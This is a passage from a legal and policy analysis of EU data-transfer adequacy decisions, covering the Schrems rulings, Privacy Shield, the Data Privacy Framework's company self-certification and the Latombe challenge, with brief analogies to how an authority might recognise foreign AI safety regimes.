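This is a reasonable defence of how the Commission picks candidates. It is less convincing for reviews, because by then companies depend on the finding and a refusal would be costly. The Commission also negotiates the arrangement, assesses the country and later reviews its own assessment. An AI authority could avoid some of this by giving the review to a body that had no part in the negotiations.

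### What adequacy does for trade

Ferracane and colleagues tried to measure how much trade is at stake. They used a gravity model, the standard tool for explaining trade between pairs of countries, with data from 1995 to 2020. They defined digital trade as services such as telecommunications, IT and broadcasting, plus electronic equipment. They compared trade between two countries before and after an adequacy decision, controlling for trade agreements with binding data protection rules. They also filtered out anything that affected all of a country's exports or imports in a given year, and any steady trend in trade between the two countries.

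These results come from estimating all four effects together, with the coefficients converted into percentages. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if adequacy had no effect.

| Digital trade between | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The EU and the United States | +8.1% | 0.024 |
| The EU and other adequate countries | +2.3% | 0.50 |
| The United States and other adequate countries | +8.3% | 0.001 |
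| Other adequate countries among themselves | −3.8% | 0.55 |

Only the two estimates that involve the United States are statistically significant. The published version, *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026), reports that adequacy raises digital trade with the EU by 7 to 9 percent compared with non-digital trade. It also finds that countries with adequacy decisions trade more with each other, but this effect depends on the United States being one of them.

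The results for the other countries are weak evidence either way. The trade database has no figures for Uruguay or five of the small territories, which leaves six countries, and Japan's decision was in force for only the last two years of the data. An earlier paper, Ferracane et al. (2023), compared Argentina and New Zealand with groups of similar countries and did find that adequacy increased their digital trade with other adequate countries. The American estimate depends on a single country, so anything else that boosted digital trade between the EU and the United States at about the same time could have inflated it.

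If the estimates are roughly right, the economic gain from adequacy is largest for the United States, which has no comprehensive federal privacy law and has twice lost its adequacy status in court. The Commission would therefore face the most pressure to approve the arrangement with the weakest legal case.

### Is the standard too high?

Christopher Kuner, a scholar of data protection law, thinks the EU's approach may lose influence abroad. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows*, he argues that many countries find essential equivalence hard to attain, and that the approval process is long and opaque. Countries may therefore look for alternatives. Canada, Japan, South Korea and the UK have all joined a group that is setting up Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a more flexible system for data transfers.

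These four countries already have adequacy decisions, so the EU's standard did not exclude them. They may want an arrangement that also covers countries the EU does not recognise. Kuner's point is stronger for countries like Kenya, which must negotiate for years without knowing when, or whether, they will succeed.

The reply to Kuner is that a lower standard would defeat the purpose of the finding. If the Commission recognised Kenya even though Kenyan law did not protect the payroll file, the employees in Lyon would lose their employer's check of that law and get nothing in return. Lynskey and colleagues distinguish lenient adequacy decisions from the human rights conditions that the EU attaches to trade deals. Those conditions push standards up in other countries, whereas a lenient decision accepts less protection for people in the EU in return for economic benefits. They quote the remark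 that "the rule of law is not up for sale", which the president of the Court of Justice made after the second *Schrems* judgment.

I find this reply mostly right about the standard itself, but it overlooks what happens when the Commission says no.

The file usually goes to Nairobi anyway, under standard contractual clauses. In a 2021 survey that Lynskey and colleagues cite, 94 percent of European respondents used such clauses. A strict standard therefore protects the employees only if the employer does its own assessment properly, and a payroll department is unlikely to study Kenyan surveillance law as carefully as the Commission would.

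The Commission can also narrow a finding instead of lowering the standard, as it did with Canada and with British immigration data.

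## What did the Court of Justice demand in the Schrems judgments?

In 2000 the Commission issued an adequacy finding for the United States. It covered American companies that had joined Safe Harbour, a scheme in which they promised to follow a set of privacy principles. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much data American intelligence services were collecting. That November the Commission concluded that the finding had serious weaknesses, but kept it. According to *Schrems* (2015), the Commission thought Safe Harbour could not continue as it was, but that revoking it would hurt the companies that used it, so it chose to discuss the shortcomings with the US government. The Court of Justice of the European Union ended the finding in that judgment, after a complaint from a single Facebook user.

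### The complaint against Facebook Ireland

Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian, had used Facebook since 2008. Like every user in the EU, he had a contract with Facebook Ireland, which sent some or all of its users' data to its parent company's servers in the United States. In June 2013 he asked the Irish data protection authority to prohibit these transfers, arguing that American law and practice did not protect the data from surveillance.

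The authority refused to investigate because it had no evidence that the NSA had accessed Schrems's own data, and it thought the Commission had already settled whether American protection was adequate. Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision prevented the authority from investigating.

The Court held that the Irish authority could not ban the transfers on the ground that American law was inadequate, but still had to examine the complaint independently and "with all due diligence". If the authority rejects a complaint, the complainant must be able to challenge the rejection in a national court. If it agrees with the complainant, it must be able to go to a national court itself, as France's CNIL could if it objected to Brazil's adequacy decision. Only the Court of Justice can then declare an adequacy decision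 invalid, because otherwise the same decision could be valid in one member state and invalid in another.

Schrems also did not need to show that the NSA had read his messages. Anyone whose data has been or could be transferred may complain, and an interference with privacy exists even if the person has suffered no harm. This matters in practice because people rarely learn that an intelligence service has looked at their data.

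### What "adequate" means

The 1995 directive required "adequate" protection without defining it. The Court held that the foreign country must in fact ensure protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, through its domestic law or international commitments. The directive was meant to keep protection high after data left the EU, and under a weaker test companies could have avoided EU rules by processing the data elsewhere.

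The foreign country may use different means from the EU, but those means must work in practice. The Commission must therefore examine practice as well as rules, and check again whenever evidence casts doubt on its finding. A court reviewing the decision must also consider what has happened since the Commission adopted it. The Commission has little discretion, and courts review its decisions strictly, because privacy is a fundamental right and a bad finding can affect very many people.

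Safe Harbour did badly on this test. Its principles applied to companies but not to American public authorities, and companies had to disregard them when they conflicted with American law. The Commission's decision contained no findings on whether the United States limited its authorities' access to the data, or on what Europeans could do about unlawful access. The Federal Trade Commission could not help Europeans challenge such access because it dealt only with commercial disputes.

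The Court then described two kinds of law that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights rules out. A law that gives public authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life (Article 7). A law that gives people no legal remedy for seeing, correcting or erasing their data fails to respect the essence of the right to effective judicial protection (Article 47). Under the Charter, a government can restrict most rights if the restriction is proportionate, but it may not touch their essence, however serious the threat.

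The Court struck down the Safe Harbour decision because the Commission had never stated in it that the United States in fact ensures adequate protection. Lynskey and colleagues call these technical grounds. The Court did not formally rule on American surveillance or examine the Safe Harbour principles, and it cited the Commission's own 2013 reports for what American authorities could do.

An authority would repeat the Commission's mistake of 2000 if it recognised a foreign AI safety regime based on the safety frameworks that developers there publish, without examining the law behind them.

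### What American surveillance law allowed

After the judgment, the Irish authority reopened the complaint. Facebook explained that it sent much of the data under standard contractual clauses, so Schrems redirected his complaint at those. The authority provisionally agreed with him about American law but doubted that a contract between two companies could solve the problem, and it asked the High Court to refer the matter to the Court of Justice. In July 2016, while that case was under way, the Commission adopted a new finding on the United States, based on a successor scheme called Privacy Shield. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on both the clauses and Privacy Shield in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020), usually known as *Schrems II*.

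The High Court had heard evidence on American law, and the US government had taken part. It found that two legal bases mattered most.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows surveillance of people outside the United States who are not US citizens. The NSA uses it for two programmes. Under PRISM, internet companies must hand over all communications to and from a "selector", such as an email address. Under Upstream, companies that run the internet's main cables and switches must let the NSA copy and filter the traffic. The NSA can also use Upstream to pick out messages that only mention a selector.

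Executive Order 12333 allows the NSA to tap cables on the floor of the Atlantic and collect data before it reaches the United States. No statute governs this activity, and the High Court found that no court oversees it.

Foreigners had little protection against either. In Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), President Obama told the agencies to keep surveillance "as tailored as feasible". The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, the most important basis for challenging unlawful surveillance, does not apply to EU citizens.

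The Court first held that the GDPR covers a commercial transfer of data between two companies even if a foreign intelligence service may later use the data. Article 45 itself requires the Commission to consider a foreign country's national security law when assessing adequacy.

### The proportionality test

Article 52 of the Charter allows a government to limit rights, including through surveillance, if the limit is set by law, respects the essence of those rights and is necessary for a legitimate aim. The Court allows limits on the protection of personal data only where they are strictly necessary. The law that permits the interference must define when and under what conditions the authorities may act, and must include minimum safeguards against abuse. A law without these rules and safeguards therefore fails the test even if the agency using it acts with restraint.

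Section 702 failed because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court did not check whether the agencies had properly selected the individuals they targeted. That court approved whole programmes on the basis of annual certifications by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, after verifying that the programmes were meant to obtain foreign intelligence. The Court of Justice found that Section 702 contained no limits on the power to run such programmes and no guarantees for foreigners who might be targeted.

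The Commission had relied on PPD-28 to fill this gap. The directive bound the agencies, but the US government accepted, when the Court asked, that individuals could not enforce it in court. PPD-28 also allowed bulk collection where the agencies could not use an identifier to focus on a specific target. Under Executive Order 12333, they could collect data in transit this way without any judicial review. The Court concluded that neither legal basis limited surveillance to what was strictly necessary.

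Here the Court relied on proportionality and did not repeat its finding that generalised access compromises the essence of privacy. That probably made the problem easier to fix, because a country can make its surveillance programmes proportionate through narrower rules and better controls, without giving them up.

### Why the Ombudsperson was not enough

In its Privacy Shield decision, the Commission acknowledged that Europeans had few remedies in the United States. It noted that these remedies did not cover some surveillance, including under Executive Order 12333, and that American courts turn away claimants who cannot show "standing", a sufficient personal stake in the case. The US government therefore created the Privacy Shield Ombudsperson, a senior State Department official who would handle complaints from Europe.

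Suppose the employer in Lyon sent its payroll file to a company in Chicago, and an employee suspected that the NSA had copied it. She could hardly prove this, so an American court would probably dismiss her claim. She could complain to the Ombudsperson, who would work with other oversight bodies and eventually confirm that any breach had been remedied.

The Court held that the employee must be able to bring legal action before an independent and impartial court to see her data or have them corrected or erased. The Ombudsperson was not independent enough. The Secretary of State appointed the Ombudsperson and received the Ombudsperson's reports, and the Commission's decision mentioned no particular protection against dismissal. The decision also did not show that the Ombudsperson could give binding orders to the intelligence services. The US government had promised that the services would correct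 any violation, but the employee could not have enforced that promise.

The United States has since created a Data Protection Review Court for such complaints. The court's independence was an issue in *Latombe*, as the law student Ksheeraja Satish notes.

### Why Privacy Shield fell at once and the clauses survived

The Court invalidated Privacy Shield with immediate effect on 16 July 2020, so companies that relied on the scheme lost their legal basis for transferring data that day. The Court sometimes keeps an invalid measure in force temporarily to avoid a legal vacuum, but it reasoned that there was none here because Article 49 of the GDPR sets out when data may leave the EU without an adequacy decision or other safeguards.

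Article 49 of the GDPR still allows transfers in specific situations, such as when a person has explicitly consented after learning of the risks, but these exceptions are not much help to a business. An employer that sends a payroll file to Chicago every month can't easily rely on them. Lawmakers could spare AI developers similar disruption if a court annuls a recognition decision by writing a transition period into the statute, since the court may not grant one.

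The Court upheld standard contractual clauses because the Commission makes no finding about any country when it approves them for use anywhere in the world. In an adequacy decision, by contrast, the Commission finds that a particular country's law provides all the necessary guarantees, and the decision is wrong if that law does not. The clauses cannot bind a foreign government, but the Court held that this alone does not make them invalid. Their validity depended on whether they could stop a transfer when the recipient was unable to keep its promises.

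In Schrems II, the Court upheld the use of standard contractual clauses for transfers. The recipient must tell the exporter if local law prevents it from complying, and the exporter must then suspend the transfer or end the contract. If the exporter does neither and nothing else can protect the data, the data protection authority must stop the transfer. Data transferred under the clauses must have the same level of protection as under an adequacy decision, so exporters have to assess foreign law themselves.

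The result was mixed for Facebook because the clauses were valid, but the Court had just found that American law failed the standard they were supposed to secure. According to Lynskey and colleagues, the Irish authority fined Meta Ireland, as the company was now called, €1.2 billion in May 2023, almost ten years after the complaint, and ordered it to suspend its transfers within five months. Meta said it would appeal and would rely in future on the Data Privacy Framework. Although the judgments took legal effect immediately, the transfers Schrems had complained about continued for years.

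### Treaties have to meet the same standard

In 2017, between the two *Schrems* judgments, the Court held that a government that cannot satisfy the Commission cannot avoid the adequacy standard by negotiating a treaty instead. The EU and Canada had signed an agreement in 2014 under which airlines would send passenger records to a Canadian authority to help fight terrorism and serious crime. The records include names, itineraries, and contact, payment and baggage details. The agreement deemed the Canadian authority to provide adequate protection as long as it complied with the agreement's terms. The European Parliament, whose approval was needed, asked the Court for an opinion.

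In Opinion 1/15, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2017) applied the test from *Schrems* and held that a transfer is lawful only if rules in the receiving country ensure essentially equivalent protection. The draft agreement with Canada on passenger data had whole articles on sensitive data, retention periods, oversight and redress. The Court's press release *The Court declares that the agreement envisaged between the European Union and Canada* (2017) explains that the systematic transfer of all passenger data is in essence permissible, but that several provisions still violated fundamental rights, so the EU could not conclude the agreement in its current form.

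Christopher Kuner notes in Verfassungsblog's *Data Protection, Data Transfers, and International Agreements* (2017) that this was the Court's first ruling on whether a draft international agreement is compatible with the Charter. The two sides therefore cannot simply agree that protection is adequate when it is not. The Court gave its opinion before the agreement was concluded, so airlines avoided the kind of sudden loss that Privacy Shield's users suffered.

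### The test as a series of questions

Taken together, the rulings require an assessor to work through roughly these questions:

1. What level of protection does EU law, read with the Charter, guarantee for these data?
2. Do the foreign country's laws or international commitments provide essentially equivalent protection, and do they work in practice?
3. Can public authorities override that protection to obtain the data?
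4. If they can, does the law itself say when, under what conditions and with what safeguards?
5. Do those rules keep access to what is strictly necessary? Generalised access to the content of communications fails without any further weighing.
6. Can the people concerned enforce their rights before an independent body that can give the authorities binding orders?
7. Are the answers still correct today?

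The Commission has the most discretion on the second question, where it can accept unfamiliar legal techniques, as it did with Japan. It has much less on the fourth, fifth and sixth, which come close to testing whether the foreign law would survive a challenge under the Charter. The Court invalidated both adequacy findings for the United States on these points.

### The double-standard objection

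American critics replied that the EU does not hold its own members to this standard. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, called *Schrems II* a "gobsmacking mix of judicial imperialism and Eurocentric hypocrisy". According to Lynskey and colleagues, the American academics Propp and Swire objected that the Court compared American practice with an idealised standard, while the actual security practices of EU countries are not subject to EU supervision.

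The Irish High Court had asked whether to compare American law with the Charter or with the member states' national laws, perhaps including their security practices. The Court of Justice of the European Union chose the GDPR read with the Charter, because the GDPR is meant to protect people consistently across the EU and the Court never interprets EU law by reference to national constitutions. The treaty's reservation of national security concerns only the member states, so the United States cannot invoke it. The ruling settles which standard applies, but it does not show that the standard is fair.

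A better reply is that the Court enforces the standard inside Europe where it has jurisdiction. In 2014 it struck down the EU's own Data Retention Directive, and much of the reasoning in *Schrems* comes from that judgment. In October 2020, three months after *Schrems II*, it ruled in *Privacy International* that member states may not make telecoms companies pass traffic and location data in bulk to intelligence agencies, even for national security. But this case law covers only duties that a state imposes on companies. When an agency taps a cable itself, EU law generally does not apply, and people must rely on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court could therefore review a European version of PRISM, but not of the cable tapping under Executive Order 12333.

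The employee in Lyon can take the French intelligence services to a French court and, if that fails, to the European Court of Human Rights, but American law offered her very little recourse. The Court of Justice pointed out that European authorities may be unable to act on complaints about what happens to data abroad, so remedies in the destination country matter a great deal.

The objection is therefore partly right. The EU asks more of the United States than it can ask of France on surveillance that agencies carry out themselves. Lowering the standard for foreign countries would remove the inconsistency without protecting anyone better, so the inconsistency is at least as good an argument for controlling European agencies more tightly. But the resentment is real, and an AI authority should expect the same complaint if it demands tests or audits abroad that it does not require at home.

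## How does company self-certification work, and who checks it?

The *Schrems* judgments were mainly about what American intelligence agencies may do with European data. Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield also set rules for the companies that receive the data, and the Data Privacy Framework (DPF) of 2023 keeps the basic design of those rules. Companies promise to follow them, and a regulator can act against companies that break the promise.

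### Why the American finding covers only some companies

In Japan and Brazil, the Commission could assess a general privacy statute and an authority that enforces it. The United States has no such federal statute, only separate laws for particular kinds of data, such as credit reports and health records. Twenty states had passed comprehensive privacy laws by July 2024, but only eight of those laws were in force, according to the European Commission's first review of the DPF, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). Illinois was not among the eight, so a payroll file sent from Lyon to Chicago could go to a company with no general duty to let the employees see their data.

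The DPF fills this gap by having companies promise to follow its privacy principles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision EU 2023/1795* (2023) covers only companies that have certified to the US Department of Commerce that they follow these principles. American companies choose whether to join, whereas in Canada a statute determines which companies the adequacy finding covers.

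### From application to public list

The payroll company in Chicago can join only if the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the power to investigate it and enforce the rules against it. The Department of Transportation can take this role for airlines and ticket agents. A company that neither agency supervises cannot join, because nobody could hold it to its promise.

The company then writes a privacy policy that reflects the principles, which the Department of Commerce drew up in consultation with the Commission. The company must follow all of them. It may not use the payroll file for a purpose incompatible with the original one. If it wants to use the file for a materially different but compatible purpose, it must let the employees opt out, and for sensitive data such as trade union membership it normally needs their explicit consent. It must keep the data secure, let employees see and correct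 them, and bind its subcontractors by contract to the same level of protection. BBB National Programs, which handles complaints for many participants, publishes model wording for these policies in which the company accepts that the principles prevail if its policy conflicts with them.

The company must also name an independent body to handle complaints. For most data, it can choose a private provider or a panel of EU data protection authorities. For employment data about European employees, whether its own or its customers', it must accept the EU authorities and pay a fee for the panel.

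Next, the company verifies that it follows its policy, either by hiring an outside reviewer or by assessing itself. If it assesses itself, then at least once a year one of its officers or representatives signs a statement that the policy is accurate and fully implemented.

The company files all this through the Department's website. A staff member checks the draft policy, confirms that the company has registered with the complaints body and, if there is any doubt, asks whether the FTC has jurisdiction. The company may publish the policy and say that it participates only after this review. Once the Department adds the company to the public list, the Lyon employer can start sending the file. The employer should first check that the listing covers human resources data, since 60 percent of participants in 2024 had certified only for other data.

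Certification lasts a year. The Department sends reminders a month, two weeks and a day before it expires, and moves companies that miss the date to a public list of former participants. A company that leaves voluntarily or lets its certification lapse can delete or return the data. It can also keep the data if it either confirms every year that it still applies the principles or protects the data in another way, such as through standard contractual clauses. If a company persistently breaks the rules, the Department gives it 30 days' notice and a chance to respond before removing it. Once removed, the company must delete or return all the data.

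By July 2024 the Department had listed more than 2,800 companies and rejected 33 applications. It usually helps applicants correct their mistakes, so the low number of rejections does not prove that the checks were lax. But the checks are of paperwork, and even the spot checks planned for listed companies cover only whether the contact person answers, whether the policy is online and still meets the requirements, and whether the complaints body is available. An official could complete these checks without learning whether the Chicago company deletes old payroll files.

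### How a promise becomes enforceable

No American statute requires companies to follow the DPF principles. Their legal force comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. If a company publicly claims to follow the principles but does not, the FTC can treat the claim as a deceptive practice. The FTC has to show that the company promised to delete the data of the employees in Lyon and failed to do so, but it does not have to show that American law gave them a right to deletion.

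The FTC applies the same theory to ordinary privacy notices. Inside Privacy reports that the agency settled with the dating app OkCupid over allegations that the app shared users' data with a third party in a way its notice did not disclose.

The FTC can use a company's general promise to comply with a privacy framework to challenge specific security failures, as it did with GoDaddy, a web hosting company. In January 2025 the FTC alleged that GoDaddy's weak security, including a failure to use multi-factor authentication or monitor for threats, had led to several data breaches. GoDaddy had said that it complied with Privacy Shield, whose principles include a promise of reasonable security, so the FTC also accused it of deceiving users about its compliance. The FTC brought this charge even though Privacy Shield had been invalid for more than four years. The settlement requires GoDaddy to set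 up a full security programme and have an independent assessor review it every two years.

This approach has weak penalties for first violations. When the FTC finds a deceptive practice, it usually seeks an order prohibiting it, often through a settlement. It can obtain civil penalties if the company later violates the order. A company that breaks its promises for the first time may therefore face only an order and some new paperwork, whereas a European authority can fine a company for its first breach of the GDPR. Lying to the Department of Commerce is riskier, because it can violate the False Statements Act, a criminal law.

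The deception theory also depends on what the company promised. Every DPF participant accepts the same principles, so it cannot weaken them in its own policy. A frontier AI developer usually writes its own safety framework, so a regulator that could only hold the developer to its commitments would have little to enforce if those commitments were weak.

### Where a complaint goes

Suppose the Chicago company also runs a budgeting app and refuses a request from a user in Lyon to delete her data. She can complain to the company, which has 45 days to respond. She can also complain to the body named in its privacy policy, which must handle her case for free. If that body is a private provider, it can require the company to delete the data and can publish its findings. If the company ignores the ruling, the provider must inform the Department of Commerce and either the FTC or a court. The Department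 can then remove the company from the list.

If these steps do not resolve the complaint, she can demand binding arbitration. One or three arbitrators hear the case in the United States, and she can take part by video. A fund financed by the participating companies covers the cost up to a limit, but she pays for her own lawyer. The arbitrators can order the company to delete the data, and she can enforce their decision in an American court. They cannot award damages, so she would have to sue separately for compensation, for example under a state consumer protection law.

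She may also write to the FTC at any time. The FTC gives priority to referrals from complaints bodies, the Department of Commerce and European authorities, but it has to decide whether there is enough evidence to act.

An employee with a complaint about her payroll file would instead go to CNIL, and a panel of EU authorities would normally give its advice within 60 days. If the company did not comply within 25 days and had no good excuse, the panel could refer it to the FTC or have the Department remove it from the list. She could not use arbitration, because the European authorities can already resolve her case.

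Few complaints reach the FTC. In November 2026, Alex Greenstein, who runs the DPF at the Department of Commerce, used this to argue that a Supreme Court ruling on the FTC's independence made no practical difference, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). He said a company would have to commit "some fairly serious malfeasance" before a complaint reached the agency. Greenstein underestimates how much the earlier stages depend on the FTC, because a company is more likely to accept a private complaints body's ruling if it expects the FTC to step in when it refuses.

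### What researchers and regulators found

The best-known test of Safe Harbour is Galexia's *The US Safe Harbor* (2008), for which the privacy consultant Chris Connolly compared the government's list of participants with the scheme's basic requirements. He did not need access to companies' computers. The list had 1,597 entries, but just 348 organisations met the requirements, equal to about 22 percent of the entries. Only 54 of those had signed up for all categories of data. The share among active members may have been higher, because the list was inaccurate. The study checked only minimum requirements, so it could not show that even the 348 handled data properly.

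Galexia also found many companies that claimed the Department of Commerce or the EU had "certified" them, when they had only certified themselves. Some privacy policies even mentioned a "Safe Harbor Act", which does not exist. Two earlier EU reviews had been negative, and Galexia found little improvement since.

After the report came out, the FTC took action against six organisations that falsely claimed to be members, as Galexia (2010) noted. It later brought cases against Google, Facebook and MySpace. In evidence to the European Parliament, Galexia (2013) said that compliance and enforcement had improved somewhat, but that false claims and non-compliance were still common. This was unfair to companies that followed the rules, since their competitors could claim the same status without complying.

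The FTC brought about 22 cases under Privacy Shield before the DPF began. Many concerned companies that claimed a certification they did not have. Four such companies settled in September 2018, according to Willkie's *False Privacy Shield Framework certification claims settled* (2018). PubKGroup describes settlements with another five companies. Four had applied for certification but never completed it. The fifth had let its certification lapse and kept the claim in its privacy policy despite warnings from the Department. It had also allegedly skipped its annual verification and ignored the rules for data it had received while certified.

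False claims of certification are easy to prove because anyone can compare a company's privacy policy with the public list of certified companies. The FTC needs internal documents to find out whether a certified company misuses data, and it used its powers to demand them from some Privacy Shield participants. The number of false-claim cases is weak evidence of how properly certified companies behaved.

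| | Safe Harbour | Privacy Shield | DPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2000 to 2015 | 2016 to 2020 | Since July 2023 |
| Principles | Privacy principles accepted by the EU in 2000 | A new set of principles | Amended Privacy Shield principles |
| Checks | Mainly the company's own declaration | Annual verification by the company or a reviewer; spot checks by the Department | Review before listing; annual verification; web searches by the Department |
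| FTC enforcement | Six false-claim cases by early 2010, later some large companies | About 22 cases by 2023, then GoDaddy | No orders by October 2024 |
| Participants | 1,597 list entries in 2008 | 2,400 after one year | More than 3,700 in November 2026 |

The Commission's 2024 review of the DPF found the necessary structures in place, but little evidence of how companies behaved. The Department had monitored them mainly through occasional web and social media searches. It had found no violations and referred no company to the FTC. The FTC said it checked for DPF violations in every privacy investigation and that several participants were under investigation.

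Complaints were also rare. BBB National Programs received 87 from people in the EU, but only two were eligible, and it closed both when the complainants stopped responding. VeraSafe, another provider, received 26, of which six were eligible. Nobody had used arbitration or complained to the panel of EU authorities, although more than half of the participants had chosen that panel.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that companies comply. The European Commission suspected that many people do not know their rights, and the employees in Lyon would probably never learn that the Chicago company had kept their file too long.

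The European Commission asked the US Department of Commerce to carry out more checks and the FTC to investigate whole sectors or specific requirements on its own initiative. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reviewed the Data Privacy Framework (DPF) in November 2024. It found that the Department had taken all relevant steps to set up certification, according to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts First Report Under Data Privacy Framework*, but warned that the Department's planned automated checks could not replace other kinds. The Commission thought it was too early to judge how well the DPF worked in practice and put off its next review for three years, according to JD Supra.

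### When self-certification is worth relying on

Because Safe Harbour had a public list and a fixed set of principles, Connolly could count its failures from outside, and the FTC had specific false statements to act on. The Department's review of each application should now catch many of the defects he found, but it cannot detect whether a company with a perfect privacy policy ignores it. That requires inspecting the company, and the DPF lets companies do this themselves.

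Removal from the list can be serious for a company that depends on European data, because its customers would need another legal basis for their transfers. It matters much less to a company that has few European customers or already uses standard contractual clauses. The FTC can issue an order against either kind of company, but only if it finds the violation and has the staff and the will to pursue it.

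Neither American agency is an ideal supervisor. The Department of Commerce issued the principles under its legal mandate to promote international commerce, so it has a reason to want many participants. *The US Department of Commerce and International Privacy Activities*, a report by the World Privacy Forum, a privacy advocacy group, accused the department of not enforcing earlier schemes rigorously. The FTC has stronger powers, but it must also cover many other areas of consumer protection. By January 2026 it had two commissioners instead of five and was focusing particularly on children's privacy, according to Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*. The president can now dismiss commissioners without cause.

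Self-certification by foreign AI developers would be harder to check than self-certification on privacy. Connolly could find missing privacy policies with a web browser, but an outsider checking whether a developer ran its dangerous-capability tests properly would need access to the model, the test results and people who can interpret them. If the developer could choose to assess itself, as DPF participants can, an AI authority would mostly be relying on the developer's own signed statement.

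## Is the current EU–US Data Privacy Framework legally secure?

The Data Privacy Framework is in force, so an EU employer can lawfully send payroll data to a certified US company. The General Court upheld the Commission's adequacy decision in September 2025, but judged it on the facts as of July 2023. President Trump has since dismissed members of one American oversight body, and the US Supreme Court has ended the legal independence of another. The decision might not survive a new challenge, and its rules for companies and the limits on intelligence agencies are not equally vulnerable.

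### How the United States answered *Schrems II*

The Court of Justice had faulted American surveillance law, which no promise by a company could fix. On 7 October 2022, President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, an instruction to the executive branch that needed no vote in Congress. According to *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025), the order requires signals intelligence (the interception of communications and other electronic signals) to be necessary and proportionate. *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) explains that the order also bans mass surveillance related to free speech and politics.

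The order and a regulation by the Attorney General also created a complaint procedure. If the employee in Lyon suspects the NSA of copying her payroll data, the Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works for the Director of National Intelligence, looks into her complaint first. She can then ask the Data Protection Review Court to review the officer's decision. The review court can examine classified material, and its rulings bind the intelligence agencies.

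Despite its name, the review court is part of the Department of Justice, not the judiciary. Christakis, Propp and Swire give two reasons in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*. Ordinary federal courts would still have turned many Europeans away for lack of standing, and a special court created by statute would almost certainly have faced a challenge to Congress's power to protect its judges from dismissal. The regulation therefore includes its own protections for the judges. The judges come from outside the executive, serve fixed renewable terms and hold no other government office. The Attorney General does not supervise their daily work and can dismiss them only for specified reasons, such as misconduct or incapacity.

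The Attorney General must consult the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan agency that Congress set up within the executive branch, before appointing judges to the review court. The board also reviews how the complaint procedure works.

| Objection in *Schrems II* | American answer |
|---|---|
| Surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary | Signals intelligence must be necessary and proportionate |
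| Europeans could not enforce the limits on surveillance | They can complain to the Civil Liberties Protection Officer and then to the review court |
| The Ombudsperson reported to the Secretary of State and had no particular protection against dismissal | The judges come from outside the executive and have protection against dismissal |
| The Ombudsperson could not give the agencies binding orders | The review court's rulings bind them |

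### *Latombe*, plea by plea

In September 2023, two months after the Commission adopted the adequacy decision, Philippe Latombe asked the General Court to annul it. Latombe is a French member of parliament and sits on the board of CNIL, but he sued in a personal capacity, as a user of IT platforms that send his data to the United States. The court refused to suspend the decision while the case was pending, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced lawsuit requesting suspension of the execution of adequacy decision*.

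In *Latombe / Kommission* (2025), the Commission, supported by Ireland and the United States, argued that Latombe had no right to bring the case. The EU General Court left that question open because it thought he would lose anyway. At the hearing, he had dropped a complaint about EU language rules, which left four pleas.

The main plea concerned the independence of the review court. Under EU law, a court must take no instructions from anyone and must be impartial between the parties, and its rules on appointment, terms of office and dismissal must leave no reasonable doubt that it meets both requirements. Latombe objected that the review court checks the decisions of an official inside the intelligence community. According to eucrim, the General Court replied that the two are institutionally separate. Latombe also objected that the oversight board, which advises on appointments, belongs to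 the executive. Nash reports that the General Court found this acceptable because the board must be bipartisan and cannot include current members of the government.

Latombe also relied on Article 47 of the Charter, which requires a tribunal "previously established by law". The review court was set up under an executive order and a regulation. The General Court held that the test is whether these texts contain enough safeguards, whatever their formal status. This fits the idea that a foreign country may protect people by different means. But one reason to insist on a statute is that the executive can revoke an order, but not a statute, on its own, whatever safeguards the order contains.

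In his second plea, Latombe argued that American agencies should need permission from a judge or another independent authority before they collect data in bulk. The General Court read *Schrems II* as requiring at least a judicial review afterwards, which the review court provides, according to Agence Europe's *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework*. Latombe also complained that the president can secretly update the list of permitted purposes for bulk collection, but the General Court rejected this too.

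Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, considers the General Court less demanding here than the Court of Justice. The General Court relied mainly on *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, which gives governments more leeway on national security. It treated the Court of Justice's stricter rulings on surveillance in *La Quadrature du Net* as irrelevant. Allioui also thinks it weakened the test by writing "substantially" instead of "essentially" equivalent. As a reader pointed out in a comment on her article, this is probably a matter of translation, because the French versions of both *Schrems* judgments also use *substantiellement*.

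Review after the fact works only if people request it. Scott reports that the review court had received just two complaints by May 2026, so there is almost no evidence of how it treats complainants.

Latombe's third plea concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, which generally lets people refuse important decisions made entirely by a computer, such as the automatic rejection of a loan. American law has no general equivalent. The General Court answered that the GDPR often still applies to the company making the decision, and that American laws on credit, employment, housing and insurance offer protection where such decisions are most likely. It accepted that some cases fall under neither, but thought these were too few to make the whole system inadequate.

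The last plea was that American law does not match the GDPR's rules on data security. The General Court disagreed, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* notes.

### Why the General Court stopped at July 2023

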